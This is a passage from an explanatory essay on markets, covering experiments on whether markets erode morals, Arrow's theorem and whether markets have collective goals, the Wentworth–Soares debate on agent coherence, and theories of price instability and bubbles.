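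In one of his examples, a loyal elderly employee called Morrie needs one more month's work to qualify for retirement, but employing him is no longer profitable for the firm. The manager may regret this and help Morrie in private life. But a commitment to profit rules out keeping him on as a favour, much as a teacher's commitment to fair marking rules out raising a student's grade because the student needs it.

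Maguire also denies that pursuing profit can be a way of caring. Profit isn't valuable for its own sake, and a manager who pursues it is aiming at something at least two steps away from anyone's welfare. Pursuing profit makes the market more efficient, and efficiency may make people better off. A manager who improves safety because uninjured workers produce more treats their safety as a means.

No price changed when Ben fell ill, and Morrie's need can affect the market only if he offers to work for less. It is therefore a weak defence of the market to say that prices already reflect people's interests, so a manager who also considered Morrie's needs would be counting them twice.

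Another reply is that kindness is often profitable. Managers who are loyal to their staff may make more money for their firms than ruthless managers do, and some come to care sincerely about their staff. Maguire compares such a manager to a young philosopher who befriends an older professor to help his career and grows fond of her, but would still drop her if she stopped being useful. The manager's concern for Morrie likewise lasts only as long as it is good for the firm.

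A better objection is that markets may not need managers to care only about profit. Gode and Sunder's random bidders did well without any motives, although they never traded at a loss, as a manager who kept Morrie would have to. Maguire leaves open how well a market would work if managers cared about other things as well as profit. The proofs of efficiency don't cover that case, so they don't show that it would go badly. Real firms sometimes keep someone like Morrie for another month, and most of them survive.

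Maguire accepts that traders can respect one another, and he doesn't argue for abolishing markets, because he doesn't know whether any workable system would do better overall. He objects that we spend much of our lives working for other people and miss the chance to do it out of concern for them. On this view, someone could support a market out of benevolence, but would have to set it aside when deciding whom to employ or what to charge.

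### The price of a mouse

Montesquieu thought commerce made people gentler, while Marx thought it brought out the worst in them. The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested a version of Marx's view in *Morals and Markets* (2013) by offering students in Bonn money in return for the death of a mouse. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would otherwise have killed them. Students first watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. The experimenters bought and looked after every mouse a student saved.

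In an experiment by Falk and Szech, some students decided alone between taking €10 and saving a mouse's life. In each of ten rounds, others bargained in pairs, as a buyer and a seller, over how to split €20. If they agreed, both took their money and the mouse died. Of the students who decided alone, 46.0 per cent took the €10, while 72.2 per cent of the sellers accepted €10 or less at least once, according to Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir's *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020). In a market with seven buyers and nine sellers, the share was 76 per cent and the average price of a mouse's life was €5.10, as The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013) reports. When Falk and Szech used goods that raised no moral question, it made little difference whether people decided alone or traded.

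About a quarter of participants refused to deal in each setting, although the sums and the number of rounds differed. *Markets Tempt*, a personal web page, quotes Falk and Szech as reporting that 22.2 per cent of traders in the pairs and 24.1 per cent in the larger market never made a deal. When students decided alone and could name a price, 27.1 per cent refused even €50.

The experiment also shows a weakness in mutual benefit as a moral ideal. A buyer and a seller who want each other to gain will readily agree to split the €20 and let the mouse die. Bruni and Sugden's motive makes people better trading partners, but it doesn't by itself protect anyone outside the deal.

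Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) objected that this wording implies a lasting change in how people think, which the experiment could not have detected. A more basic problem is that the people who decided alone chose once, while the traders had ten rounds in which they could give in.

### One round or ten

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir separated the two. Their students in Zurich could either share up to 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters give 60 francs to a charity for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Some pairs bargained for three minutes over how to split the 20 francs, and if they agreed, the charity got nothing. In other pairs, one student alone decided which splits to accept. Half the groups did this once. The other half did it ten times, and one round, drawn at random, counted. The students faced a moral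 choice, since in a separate group of 62, all but one expected most others to call taking the money inappropriate.

The table gives the share of students who were willing, at least once, to give up the operation for 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Falk and Szech in effect compared the top left of this table with the bottom right, and Bartling and colleagues found much the same gap between those two groups. But most of the gap came from repetition. Bargaining made almost no difference in a single round, and over ten rounds it made a difference of 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

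Part of the effect of repetition arises because both teams classified people by the lowest price they accepted in any round. If someone has a 15 per cent chance of accepting a low price in each round, the chance that they do so at least once in ten rounds is about 80 per cent. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price, the ten-round figures fell to about 57 per cent, both with and without bargaining. That is still well above 41 per cent, so repetition seems to have had some real effect too. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people who have behaved well in one round may feel entitled to behave worse in another, but they didn't design the experiment to test this.

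The result removes the best evidence that markets erode morals, but it doesn't prove that markets have no such effect. Each group had only about 100 people whose choices counted, so a market effect of 10 percentage points could have gone unnoticed. The measure could also hide some erosion, because a bargainer who would have settled for 8 francs but got 12 counted as holding out for more than 10. Bartling and colleagues checked this by counting everyone who accepted any split, and again found no significant difference.

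Their design also leaves out competition. Falk and Szech's larger market had more sellers than buyers, so a seller who refused to trade could expect a buyer to find another mouse. "Someone else will do it anyway" is a common excuse in real markets, but two people bargaining alone can't use it. Repetition is also common in real markets, since a butcher sells meat every day. But officials and charity workers face the same choices repeatedly too, so it would be odd to attribute its effects to markets.

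### Forty-five experiments on one question

By this time several other teams had run their own experiments and reached conflicting results. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore asked many teams to each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and ran 45 of the designs at once on 18,123 people. In one experiment, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned 10 pence for each. In the competitive version, they earned another 70 pence if they reported more than a rival. In another experiment, whoever did best out of 25 people at a tedious task won £10, and everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

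Competition made people behave slightly worse on average, by about 0.086 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ from the average, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If behaviour follows a bell curve, an average person in the competitive groups behaved about as well as the person ranked 47th from the bottom among 100 people in the control groups.

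Results differed between designs much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies across designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could therefore report a clear result in either direction, and Falk and Szech also used only one design.

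Even this small average may be too high. In four designs, people dropped out of the competitive and control groups at different rates, which can bias a comparison. Without those designs, the average falls to about 0.066. The half of the designs that the teams rated more highly gave no clear evidence of harm. But participants competed only briefly, online, against people they didn't know, and stronger pressures might do more damage.

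Most of these contests also weren't markets. Nobody in the puzzle experiment buys or sells anything, and competition lets people gain another 70 pence by lying, so they may lie more without having changed their values. In one of the designs, only the losers of a contest became more dishonest afterwards, by 0.34 standard deviations, according to The Conversation (2023). If that holds up, losing may do more harm than competing. But the finding came from an exploratory analysis that nobody had yet repeated.

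### Months and lifetimes

A one-hour laboratory experiment can't show whether a change lasts. Satz describes a trial in Haifa, where six day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine three months later. Satz thinks that parents had stopped seeing lateness as an imposition on the staff and started seeing it as something they could buy. They may also have taken a modest fine as a sign that the staff didn't mind much. Satz also cites Bruno Frey's finding that people became less willing to accept a nuclear waste site nearby when offered money for it. Both cases involve putting a price on something people had treated as a duty. Neither shows what happens to people who trade in ordinary goods, where nobody expected a favour.

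The best-known evidence links involvement in markets with greater fairness. For *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 populations divide money with an anonymous partner. They measured involvement in markets by the share of calories people bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering. Where people bought more of their food, they tended to make fairer offers. *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* reviews several related studies with similar findings, although the support was weak in one. In another, the most generous and trusting community was a rural American one, the only community studied that was in a fully market-based society.

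Trade may teach people to treat strangers fairly. A shopkeeper who cheats loses customers, and honest habits may carry over into an experimenter's game. But the same pattern would appear if fair-minded communities found it easier to start trading, or if something else encouraged both. Rural Americans differ from hunter-gatherers in having courts, schools and much more money, as well as shops. Henrich's team took some such differences into account and found that fairness also went with belonging to a world religion. They could not assign communities to markets at random, though, and Bartling and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational.

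In the ultimatum game, a person may offer half because they fear that the partner will refuse less. Generous offers are better evidence of fairness in games where the partner can't refuse, and Henrich's team used one of those too. Even there, people who are used to handling cash with strangers may have different expectations. Market experience also can't explain all the differences in offers, since Lin and colleagues found that students' ultimatum offers varied a good deal between countries where nearly everyone buys their food.

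The best estimate is therefore that competition worsens behaviour by less than a tenth of a standard deviation over a few minutes, and buying and selling could have no separate effect. Years of trade might do more harm, or some good. Researchers could find out by measuring how fairly people treat strangers in villages about to get a road to a market town, then returning some years later to compare them with similar villages still waiting for a road.

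## Whether a market has collective goals at all

Each trader brings their own aims to the market. Writers who praise markets for serving "collective goals" assume that the traders also want something as a group. A person with consistent wants can rank their options. If Ann prefers a loaf to a ball of wool, and the wool to a coin, she prefers the loaf to the coin. A group can have goals in this sense only if its members' rankings can be combined into one.

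### Three people divide twelve loaves

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl vote on three ways to divide 12 loaves among themselves. Each cares only about how many loaves they get.

| Division | Ann | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Ben and Carl vote for Y over X, Ann and Carl for Z over Y, and Ann and Ben for X over Z. Whichever division they choose, two of them will vote to replace it. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

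The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of the following conditions, given here as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents them:

1. The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. It always produces a complete ranking for the group, possibly with ties but without cycles.
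3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. No one person's preferences always decide the result.
5. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

The fifth condition is the least obvious. Suppose five villagers are choosing between a borewell, a tanker and a pipe, and each gives 2 points to their favourite and 1 to their second choice. Three of them rank the borewell first, the tanker second and the pipe last. The other two rank the tanker first, the pipe second and the borewell last. The tanker wins with 7 points to the borewell's 6. If those two villagers move the pipe to last place, the borewell wins with 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank the borewell against the tanker. Under such a rule, people can also change the winner by lying about how they rank an option that has no chance of winning.

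In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow treated both markets and elections as ways of combining many people's tastes, and asked whether either could be as consistent as one person's choices. He thought inconsistency very likely when people care only about their own consumption, as Ann, Ben and Carl do. The Kaldor–Hicks test, which approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers, has a similar defect. Arrow cites Tibor Scitovszky's finding that the test can approve a change and then approve reversing it.

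Arrow's first condition may seem too strict for a market, where nearly everyone wants more goods. Le Breton and Weymark, in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, survey what happens to his conditions when preferences are restricted in ways like this. The restriction doesn't prevent cycles in majority voting, as the votes on dividing the loaves show, since they go round in a cycle even though everyone wants more bread.

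Voluntary trade avoids cycles in another way. Suppose the group prefers one allocation to another only when someone gains and nobody loses. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except the second, which it fails because it leaves most pairs of allocations unranked. Ann, Ben and Carl would never all agree to move between X, Y and Z, so the rule doesn't rank those divisions.

Adding up how strongly people prefer things, as Harsanyi's planner does, produces a complete ranking, but it requires deciding how to compare different people's utilities. Arrow's framework leaves out such comparisons because he thought they were meaningless.

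### A process without a ranking

The economist James Buchanan thought it was a mistake to expect a group to be consistent. In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, Buchanan (1954) argued that only individuals have aims, so only individuals can be rational or irrational. A market, in his view, is a process in which people make their own choices, producing an allocation that no one has ranked above the alternatives. He wrote that voting and the market rest on a "philosophy of individualism which presumes no social utility", in a sentence that DBx (2017) highlights in *Quotation of the Day*. Buchanan even saw some merit in voting cycles, because a majority that keeps changing can't exploit the same minority for long.

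Hayek argued in *The Mirage of Social Justice* that a household or a firm has a single hierarchy of ends, because whoever runs it decides what comes first. A market order serves the different ends of everyone who takes part, and has no common scale for ranking them. Hayek considered this a great advantage, since people can cooperate without agreeing on what matters. Ann can sell bread to someone who campaigns against her church. Boettke and Leeson connect this with Arrow's result in *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*. They read both men as showing that a society can be sure of coherent choices only if a single will replaces the many, which is incompatible with a free society.

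Buchanan and Hayek seem right that a market has no collective goals. The weighted sum of utilities that an equilibrium maximises isn't evidence of such goals, because its weights change with what people own. But governments have to choose a market's rules, such as who may draw from a well or whether to tax a dye works, and they need a reason to choose one rule over another. As Econlib points out, economists who study climate change and taxation still use social welfare functions. Such a function can express a moral judgement about how to weigh people's interests without describing what the group wants.

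Arrow also distinguished between tastes and values. Someone's tastes rank outcomes by their own consumption, while their values include everything they care about, such as equality. He thought that markets reflect only tastes. A resident of Pune may believe that nobody in Paithan should go thirsty, but this belief affects the price of water only if he pays for some of their water. If collective goals exist, they are more likely to be shared values like this one than patterns of purchases. But adding up everyone's values would also require judging which ones count. Arrow observed that a dislike of factory smoke on one's own land is formally no different from a dislike of other people's religion on another continent.

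*A market is a neural network* compares the flow of money from consumers back to suppliers with the way a learning program adjusts itself. It too holds that markets are not agents, but it notes that they contain firms, which do make plans and may pursue them at other people's expense. Volkswagen, for example, sold cars with software that deceived emissions tests. The essay leaves open whether meeting consumer demand is like maximising a well-defined function, such as the utility of one imaginary consumer.

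### One consumer who stands for everyone

Economists call that imaginary consumer a representative agent. Given the group's total budget, the representative agent would buy exactly what the group buys in total. If a group has one, an economist can analyse the group's purchases as if a single person had made them.

William Gorman's *Community Preference Fields* (1953) gives the condition for a representative to exist no matter how the group's money is divided. At any prices, everyone must spend an extra coin in the same way, whether they are rich or poor. In symbols, the most utility that person i can get from a budget m at prices p must have the form aᵢ(p) + b(p)m, where aᵢ may differ between people but b may not. For example, Ann might first buy 2 loaves and Ben might first buy 2 units of wool, and then each might spend half of any remaining money on bread and half on wool. Their tastes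 differ, but moving a coin from one to the other doesn't change their total purchases, as long as both can still afford what they buy first.

With their tastes from the earlier examples, Ann and Ben fail this condition. Ann spends two thirds of an extra coin on bread and Ben spends one third, so moving a coin from her to him cuts total spending on bread by a third of a coin. That is why bread and wool had the same price when Ann and Ben had equal endowments, but bread cost 7/5 as much as wool when Ann owned three quarters of everything. The total amounts of bread and wool were the same in both cases, so a single consumer with fixed tastes of the usual smooth kind could not have produced both prices.

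We can still find a representative consumer for each division of wealth. When Ann owns three quarters of both goods, one with utility (7/12) ln b + (5/12) ln w accounts for the prices. When everyone owns equal amounts, both coefficients have to be 1/2. So in this example the "group's tastes" change when wealth moves, even though nobody's own tastes do.

Gorman's condition is very restrictive, since a farm labourer and a builder are unlikely to spend an extra ₹100 in the same way. Alan Kirman argued in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992) that economists had no good justification for treating a whole economy as one consumer. He also showed that even when a representative consumer exists, it can match two people's total purchases but prefer an outcome that both of them consider worse. Economists can therefore predict accurately what a group will buy without knowing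 what would be good for its members.

### Two offers that nobody accepts

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents for AI safety, once took markets as evidence that a capable system need not have a single ranking of outcomes. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, disagreed. Soares later published a stylised dialogue that combines a public debate between Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky with his own conversation with Wentworth the next morning. Soares wrote it all in his own voice and supplied the numerical examples, but Wentworth said it did not misrepresent his views in any important way.

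Their argument begins with people who trade in circles. Someone who pays to swap wool for bread, then pays to swap the bread back for the same wool, loses money each time around. Wentworth accepted that markets generally avoid this, but a trader with a utility function must also avoid passing up guaranteed gains. Suppose Bob can get 1 pepper for 1 of his mushrooms, and 2 mushrooms for 1 of his peppers. If he refuses both offers, he has one fewer mushroom than if he had accepted both.

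Wentworth thought a market could pass up gains like this, partly because its response to an offer depends on who owns what. Soares's figures for this point contain a calculus error, but Ann and Ben can illustrate the point instead. Suppose an outsider offers them 0.6 units of wool for half a loaf. Either would accept if they had traded from equal endowments, but both refuse if Ann started with 9 units of each good and Ben with 3, because half a loaf is then worth 0.7 units of wool to them. Soares replied that this shows only that the group's preferences can't be about totals, and that they could still be about how much each person has.

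Wentworth's second example allows for that. Two traders, Alice and Bob, receive two offers, and each of them can veto either one.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| One offer | loses 1 pepper | gains 2 mushrooms |
| Another offer | gains 3 peppers | loses 2 mushrooms |
| Side payment | gives 1 pepper | receives 1 pepper |
| All three together | gains 1 pepper | gains 1 pepper |

Alice vetoes the offer that would make her lose a pepper, and Bob vetoes the one that would make him lose 2 mushrooms. Yet if they accepted both offers and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would be one pepper better off. Wentworth concluded that a group of agents is not, in general, an agent itself.

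Soares objected that capable traders who wanted more peppers would find the side deal. Wentworth asked how they would choose among the possible deals, given that their utilities have no common unit. Soares agreed that utilities alone can't settle this and said the traders also need some idea of what is fair. He suggested that in simple bargaining games each person might get a utility halfway between the utilities of their best and worst possible deals. That rule doesn't require a common unit, because doubling all of Bob's utilities doesn't change which deal is halfway for him.

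Soares thought side payments might not be necessary. Suppose Alice and Bob know they will receive one of two equally likely offers. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain almost $500,000. Once the offer arrives, though, the one who loses by it could save $1 by vetoing it. Soares expected sufficiently intelligent agents to keep such agreements without anyone enforcing them, though most people would want a contract.

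By the end of the dialogue, Wentworth accepts that smart agents might combine into one, but still thinks his description fits many existing systems, including bacteria and financial markets. Soares agrees that many systems are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding guaranteed losses. Wentworth's example shows that a group can avoid being exploited without having a complete ranking, as long as its members can't make side deals. Soares gives a good reason to doubt that such a group would still lack a complete ranking if its members could bargain easily. Neither measured how often real traders fail to take such gains.

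### A contract about pizza

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) write that Soares had convinced Wentworth he was wrong, and they develop Soares's argument. They imagine themselves, John and David, sharing a pizza and swapping toppings only when both agree. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they may be stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

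Each could agree to give up a veto, but whether both gain depends on the terms. Suppose that on 20 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on another 60 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, John's total utility is 100 and David's is 200. If both always gave them up, John's total would rise to 200 but David's would fall to 180. They can instead agree that John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of one third, decided by a draw when they sign the contract. On average they still eat anchovy on 60 evenings, but have pepperoni instead of mushroom on the other 20. John can then expect a total of 120 and David 220. After the draw, a single ranking, possibly with ties, describes the choices they make together.

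Wentworth and Lorell present this as a proof sketch. John and David have to look ahead when they sign the contract, but not when they swap pizzas. They also have to expect the same offers, or they may not agree on the probabilities. Bargaining over the terms could also fail.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, replied that a single agent doesn't need to fill the gaps in its preferences to avoid ending up with something worse than it could have had. It can accept anchovy if it sees that an offer of pepperoni will follow. That seems right for one agent planning alone, but John can't rely on this plan, because David would rather keep the anchovy once they have it. John and David still need a contract, or at least some trust.

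*Why Not Subagents?* also challenges economists who deny that real markets have a representative agent. If a contract could give traders gains they are missing, somebody could arrange it and take a cut, so the paper asks why nobody is getting rich that way. Some people do, such as insurers and futures exchanges, which make money by selling such contracts. But nobody can profit by arranging a contract that costs more to arrange than it gains, like the one between the dye works and the fishers. A market can therefore lack a single ranking even though everyone in it is sensible.

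### Telling a machine what a group wants

A machine built to serve many people needs an objective. Its builder may want to take that objective from a market, where people have already shown what they will pay for.

Suppose a machine manages imports for Ann and Ben and can buy a little bread abroad at 1.2 units of wool per loaf. It learns its objective from their market when Ann has 9 units of each good and Ben has 3. A loaf is then worth 1.4 units of wool, so importing bread is worthwhile. If the government later makes their endowments equal, a loaf is worth only 1 unit of wool at home. A machine that keeps its old objective will go on importing bread even though both would rather keep the wool.

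The machine could avoid this mistake by checking the current price before each purchase. For small decisions like this, prices are a useful guide to what people will give up to get something else, given their endowments. But the machine can't learn from prices whether the government should have equalised those endowments. Ann would veto the transfer and Ben would welcome it, so their willingness to trade doesn't provide a joint ranking of the two distributions. A machine that can affect who owns what, for instance by setting taxes or choosing whom to hire, needs some other basis for those decisions.

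Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat combining the preferences of everyone a machine affects as a basic problem of AI alignment, the effort to make machines do what people want. They argue that a coherent social welfare function cannot rest only on each person's view of their own utility. People also have to judge together which values to pursue, and some will disagree with the result.

If Soares is right, very capable traders might agree by contract on a single joint ranking. But each would sign only if they expected to do at least as well with the contract as without it, so the terms would still depend on what they owned beforehand. In the drought, the builder could pay more than the labourer for the last drum of water. Unless the labourer had something else to offer, any deal that gave her the drum would leave the builder or the driver worse off than if the driver sold it to the builder.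 A machine that carried out the contract among the three would deliver the water to the building site.

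## Why market prices swing and may not settle

The machine that imports bread for Ann and Ben can check the price before each purchase. That works if the current price is close to the one at which supply and demand balance, but often it isn't. People call markets unstable for several reasons, not all of which are faults.

Suppose a loaf of bread usually costs 1 coin. The harvest fails, and the price rises to 2 and stays there until the next harvest. This rise is a response to news, and without it people would have queued for bread. If the price instead jumps to 4 and drops back to 2 a month later, with no further news about the harvest, it has moved more than the news justified. Economists call this excess volatility. A price can also rise and fall for years without reaching equilibrium, even though harvests and tastes stay the same. Or it can halve within minutes because buyers have briefly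 disappeared, and recover when they return.

### Raising the price of whatever runs short

The welfare theorems describe markets at equilibrium but do not explain how prices reach it. In the usual story, an imaginary auctioneer calls out prices and asks what everyone would buy and sell. He raises the prices of goods in short supply and lowers those of goods in surplus, and nobody trades until every market balances. The prices change according to dpᵢ/dt = fᵢ(p), where pᵢ is the price of good i and fᵢ is the excess demand for it.

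This works for Ann and Ben. When they start with equal endowments and wool costs 1 coin, bread is in surplus at any price above 1 coin and in short supply at any price below it, so the price approaches 1 coin from any starting point.

With only two goods, the auctioneer's rule always leads to an equilibrium. It also works with more goods if they are all substitutes, so that a rise in the price of one makes people want more of every other. *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) gave the first examples in which the rule fails.

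In the simplest one, three people each own one good and want to consume it with an equal amount of a second. Ann owns a crate of bread and eats it only with cheese. Ben owns a crate of cheese and eats it only with wine, and Carl owns a crate of wine and drinks it only with bread. If bread, cheese and wine cost b, c and w coins a crate, Ann can afford b/(b + c) crates each of bread and cheese, so she sells the other c/(b + c) crates of her bread. Carl buys w/(w + b) crates of bread. Excess demand for bread is w/(w + b) − c/(b + c), and the other two goods follow the same pattern. When all three prices are equal, everyone sells half a crate and every market balances.

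Now suppose bread costs 2 coins and the others 1.

| Prices of bread, cheese and wine | Bread | Cheese | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | balanced | 1/6 short | 1/6 left over |
| 1, 2, 1 | 1/6 left over | balanced | 1/6 short |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1/6 short | 1/6 left over | balanced |

The supply of bread matches demand, so the auctioneer leaves its price alone. But Ann is rich and wants more cheese than Ben will sell, so cheese becomes more expensive while wine becomes cheaper. Carl, who earns his income by selling wine, can then afford less bread, and the price of bread starts to fall. Eventually cheese costs 2 coins and the others cost 1 each, and the price of wine starts to rise in the same way. The high price passes from bread to cheese to wine and back to bread, forever.

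Scarf's proof uses two quantities that stay constant. The sum of the squared prices is constant because its rate of change is 2(b·f(bread) + c·f(cheese) + w·f(wine)), which is zero by Walras's law. In this example the product of the three prices is constant too. If the prices start at 2, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 6 and their product is 2. At equilibrium the three prices would be equal, so for their squares to add up to 6, each would have to be √2, which makes the product about 2.83. Prices that start at 2, 1 and 1 can therefore never reach equilibrium.

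Few people have tastes so rigid that they refuse cheese when they run out of bread, but Scarf also built examples with more flexible tastes and concluded that instability seemed fairly common. He suggested that real economies might be unstable too, which might even explain part of the business cycle. He also suggested that the adjustment rule might be wrong, since it describes a process in time but leaves out saving and interest, or that real people's tastes and possessions might be more alike than those in his examples.

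*Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports a laboratory test in which people traded with one another in a double auction, with no auctioneer to adjust prices. Average prices still circled in the direction the theory predicted, and they converged in the versions where it predicted convergence. So the auctioneer's rule describes real traders' price movements better than its critics might expect. The experiment can't show how common the tastes that make prices circle are, because the experimenters chose them. *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example* (Kumar and Shubik, 2004) finds that an equilibrium can be stable under one way of adjusting prices and unstable under another.

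### How little individual good sense implies

Between 1972 and 1974 Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that sensible behaviour by individuals implies very little about the total demand of a group. Excess demand has to vary continuously with prices, obey Walras's law, and stay the same if all prices double. If there are at least as many people as goods, any set of functions that meets these conditions can be produced exactly by some group of people with ordinary, consistent tastes and endowments, at least as long as no price gets close to zero. Under the auctioneer's rule, prices could therefore follow almost any path.

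Equilibria still exist under the same assumptions and are still efficient, so the result doesn't show that the theory of equilibrium has collapsed, as some writers think. It also doesn't show that actual economies are unstable, because the proof uses imaginary people whose tastes and possessions are chosen to produce the result, and real people's may differ. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that anyone who can observe individual endowments can still test the theory against data. The result does defeat the argument that prices must settle because everyone is rational, so defenders of markets who claim that prices settle need evidence about the people in those markets.

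In 1978, Donald Saari and Carl Simon found that an auctioneer's rule for adjusting prices can reliably lead to equilibrium only if it takes account of how excess demand for nearly every good responds to nearly every price. The auctioneer would therefore need a great deal of central knowledge, which Hayek had praised prices for making unnecessary.

### Farmers who plant on last year's price

Prices can also fail to settle because production takes time. Suppose people want 100 − P sacks of onions at a price of P, and farmers plant according to last year's price, bringing 1.2 times that price minus 10 sacks to market. At a price of 50, people want 50 sacks and farmers grow 50, so 50 is the equilibrium price.

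If the price is 55 one year, farmers grow 1.2 × 55 − 10 = 56 sacks the next, which all sell only if the price drops to 44. At that price, they plant enough for only 42.8 sacks the following year, and the price rises to 57.2. It then falls to 41.4 and rises to 60.4. Each year the price is 1.2 times as far from equilibrium as the year before, on the opposite side. If farmers responded less strongly, growing 0.8 times last year's price plus 10, the equilibrium would be the same but the swings would shrink, with the price going from 55 to 46 to 53.2.

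The agricultural economist Mordecai Ezekiel set out this theory in *The Cobweb Theorem* (1938), named after the pattern the prices make on a graph. Its weakness is the assumption that farmers never learn. If farmers who expected 55 and got 44 now plan for the average, 49.5, they grow 49.4 sacks and the price is 50.6, very near equilibrium. John Muth argued in 1961 that people who understand their market would not make the same mistake every other year. A merchant who could store the crop could also buy at 44 and sell at 57.2, which would raise the low price and lower the high one.

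The results of experiments by Cars Hommes and colleagues fall between Ezekiel's account and Muth's. Participants forecast prices in a market like this one, where planning on last year's price would have made the swings grow. Prices averaged close to equilibrium but fluctuated more than they would have if everyone had forecast as well as possible.

### Shares and the dividends they pay

Excess volatility is harder to detect, because we need to know how much prices should have moved. In *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* (1981), Robert Shiller found a way to estimate this for shares.

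A share is worth the dividends it will pay, discounted because they come later. For each year from 1871 to 1979, Shiller calculated what a US share index would have been worth to an investor who knew all the later dividends, with an assumed value for those after 1979. This is the perfect-foresight price, p*. If the actual price p is the best available forecast of p*, then p* = p + u, where the error u has no correlation with p, because a forecaster could have used any correlation to improve the forecast. The variance of p* is therefore the variance of p plus the variance of u, so p should vary less than p*. Similarly, a weather forecaster who knows only the average temperature predicts the same figure every day, while the real temperature varies.

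Shiller found instead that actual prices varied more than perfect-foresight prices. After he removed the long-run trend, the standard deviation was 50.1 for actual prices and 9.0 for perfect-foresight prices. In a second data set, based on the Dow Jones index from 1928, actual prices varied 13 times as much as perfect-foresight prices.

Critics found problems in the statistics. Managers keep dividends smooth even when a firm's prospects change, and a century of data records only one of the ways events could have gone. John Campbell and Shiller later used methods that assumed less about trends and still found that forecasts of dividends couldn't explain most of the movement in stock prices.

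Another reply is that the discount rate varies, whereas Shiller's main test held it constant. Suppose a share will pay 4 coins next year and its dividend grows by 2 per cent a year. If investors require a return of 6 per cent, it is worth 4/(0.06 − 0.02) = 100 coins. If they become nervous and require 7 per cent, it is worth 80, though nobody expects a smaller dividend. Shiller had calculated that to explain the swings in prices, the required return after inflation would need a standard deviation of more than 4 percentage points, which he thought implausibly large. John Cochrane, in *Discount Rates* (2011), argued that required returns do vary this much. When prices are high compared with dividends, investors tend to earn low returns afterwards, and dividends don't grow unusually fast.

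That pattern would also appear if investors had paid too much. Cochrane's evidence shows that prices vary mostly with the returns investors later earn, but not whether investors knowingly accepted those returns. So share prices move more than dividends can explain, but this alone doesn't prove that anyone is making a mistake.

In *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1989), David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers found it difficult to explain more than a third of the variance in US share returns with economic news. They also looked up what newspapers had said about the 50 largest one-day market movements between 1946 and 1987. Some had an obvious cause, such as President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, when the market fell 6.6 per cent. The press gave only weak explanations for many others, and reporters could identify no reason for the 6.7 per cent fall on 3 September 1946.

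Traders may know things that newspapers don't report. Kenneth French and Richard Roll (1986) studied the second half of 1968, when the New York Stock Exchange closed on most Wednesdays to catch up on paperwork. News arrived on those Wednesdays as usual, so if news alone moved prices, they should have moved about as much between Tuesday's close and Thursday's close as over any two working days. They moved only slightly more than over one. Much of the volatility therefore depends on people trading. French and Roll thought the main reason was that traders act on private information when the market is open, and attributed only 4 to 12 per cent of the daily variance to mispricing.

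### Bubbles where everyone knows the value

Laboratory markets avoid this argument because the experimenter decides what a share is worth. In the best-known series, *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988), traders received cash and shares and could buy and sell for 15 periods, or in some sessions 30. In a typical session, a share paid its owner 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents at the end of each period, with equal probability, and was worthless after the last. The average dividend was 24 cents, so a share was worth about $3.60 at the start and 24 cents less each period, all of which the instructions explained.

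Prices in 14 of the 22 experiments formed a bubble and then crashed. They often started below the dividend value, climbed well above it, and stayed there until near the end. Vernon Smith's earlier classroom markets had used almost the same auction, but nobody could resell, and prices settled quickly. In these experiments traders could resell, so a trader might sensibly pay $4 for a share worth $2.40 if somebody else seemed likely to pay $4.50. Prices also overshot and crashed among Ross Miller's random trading programs once the market had two seasons, and he suggested that beginners in an unfamiliar market may behave somewhat like those programs.

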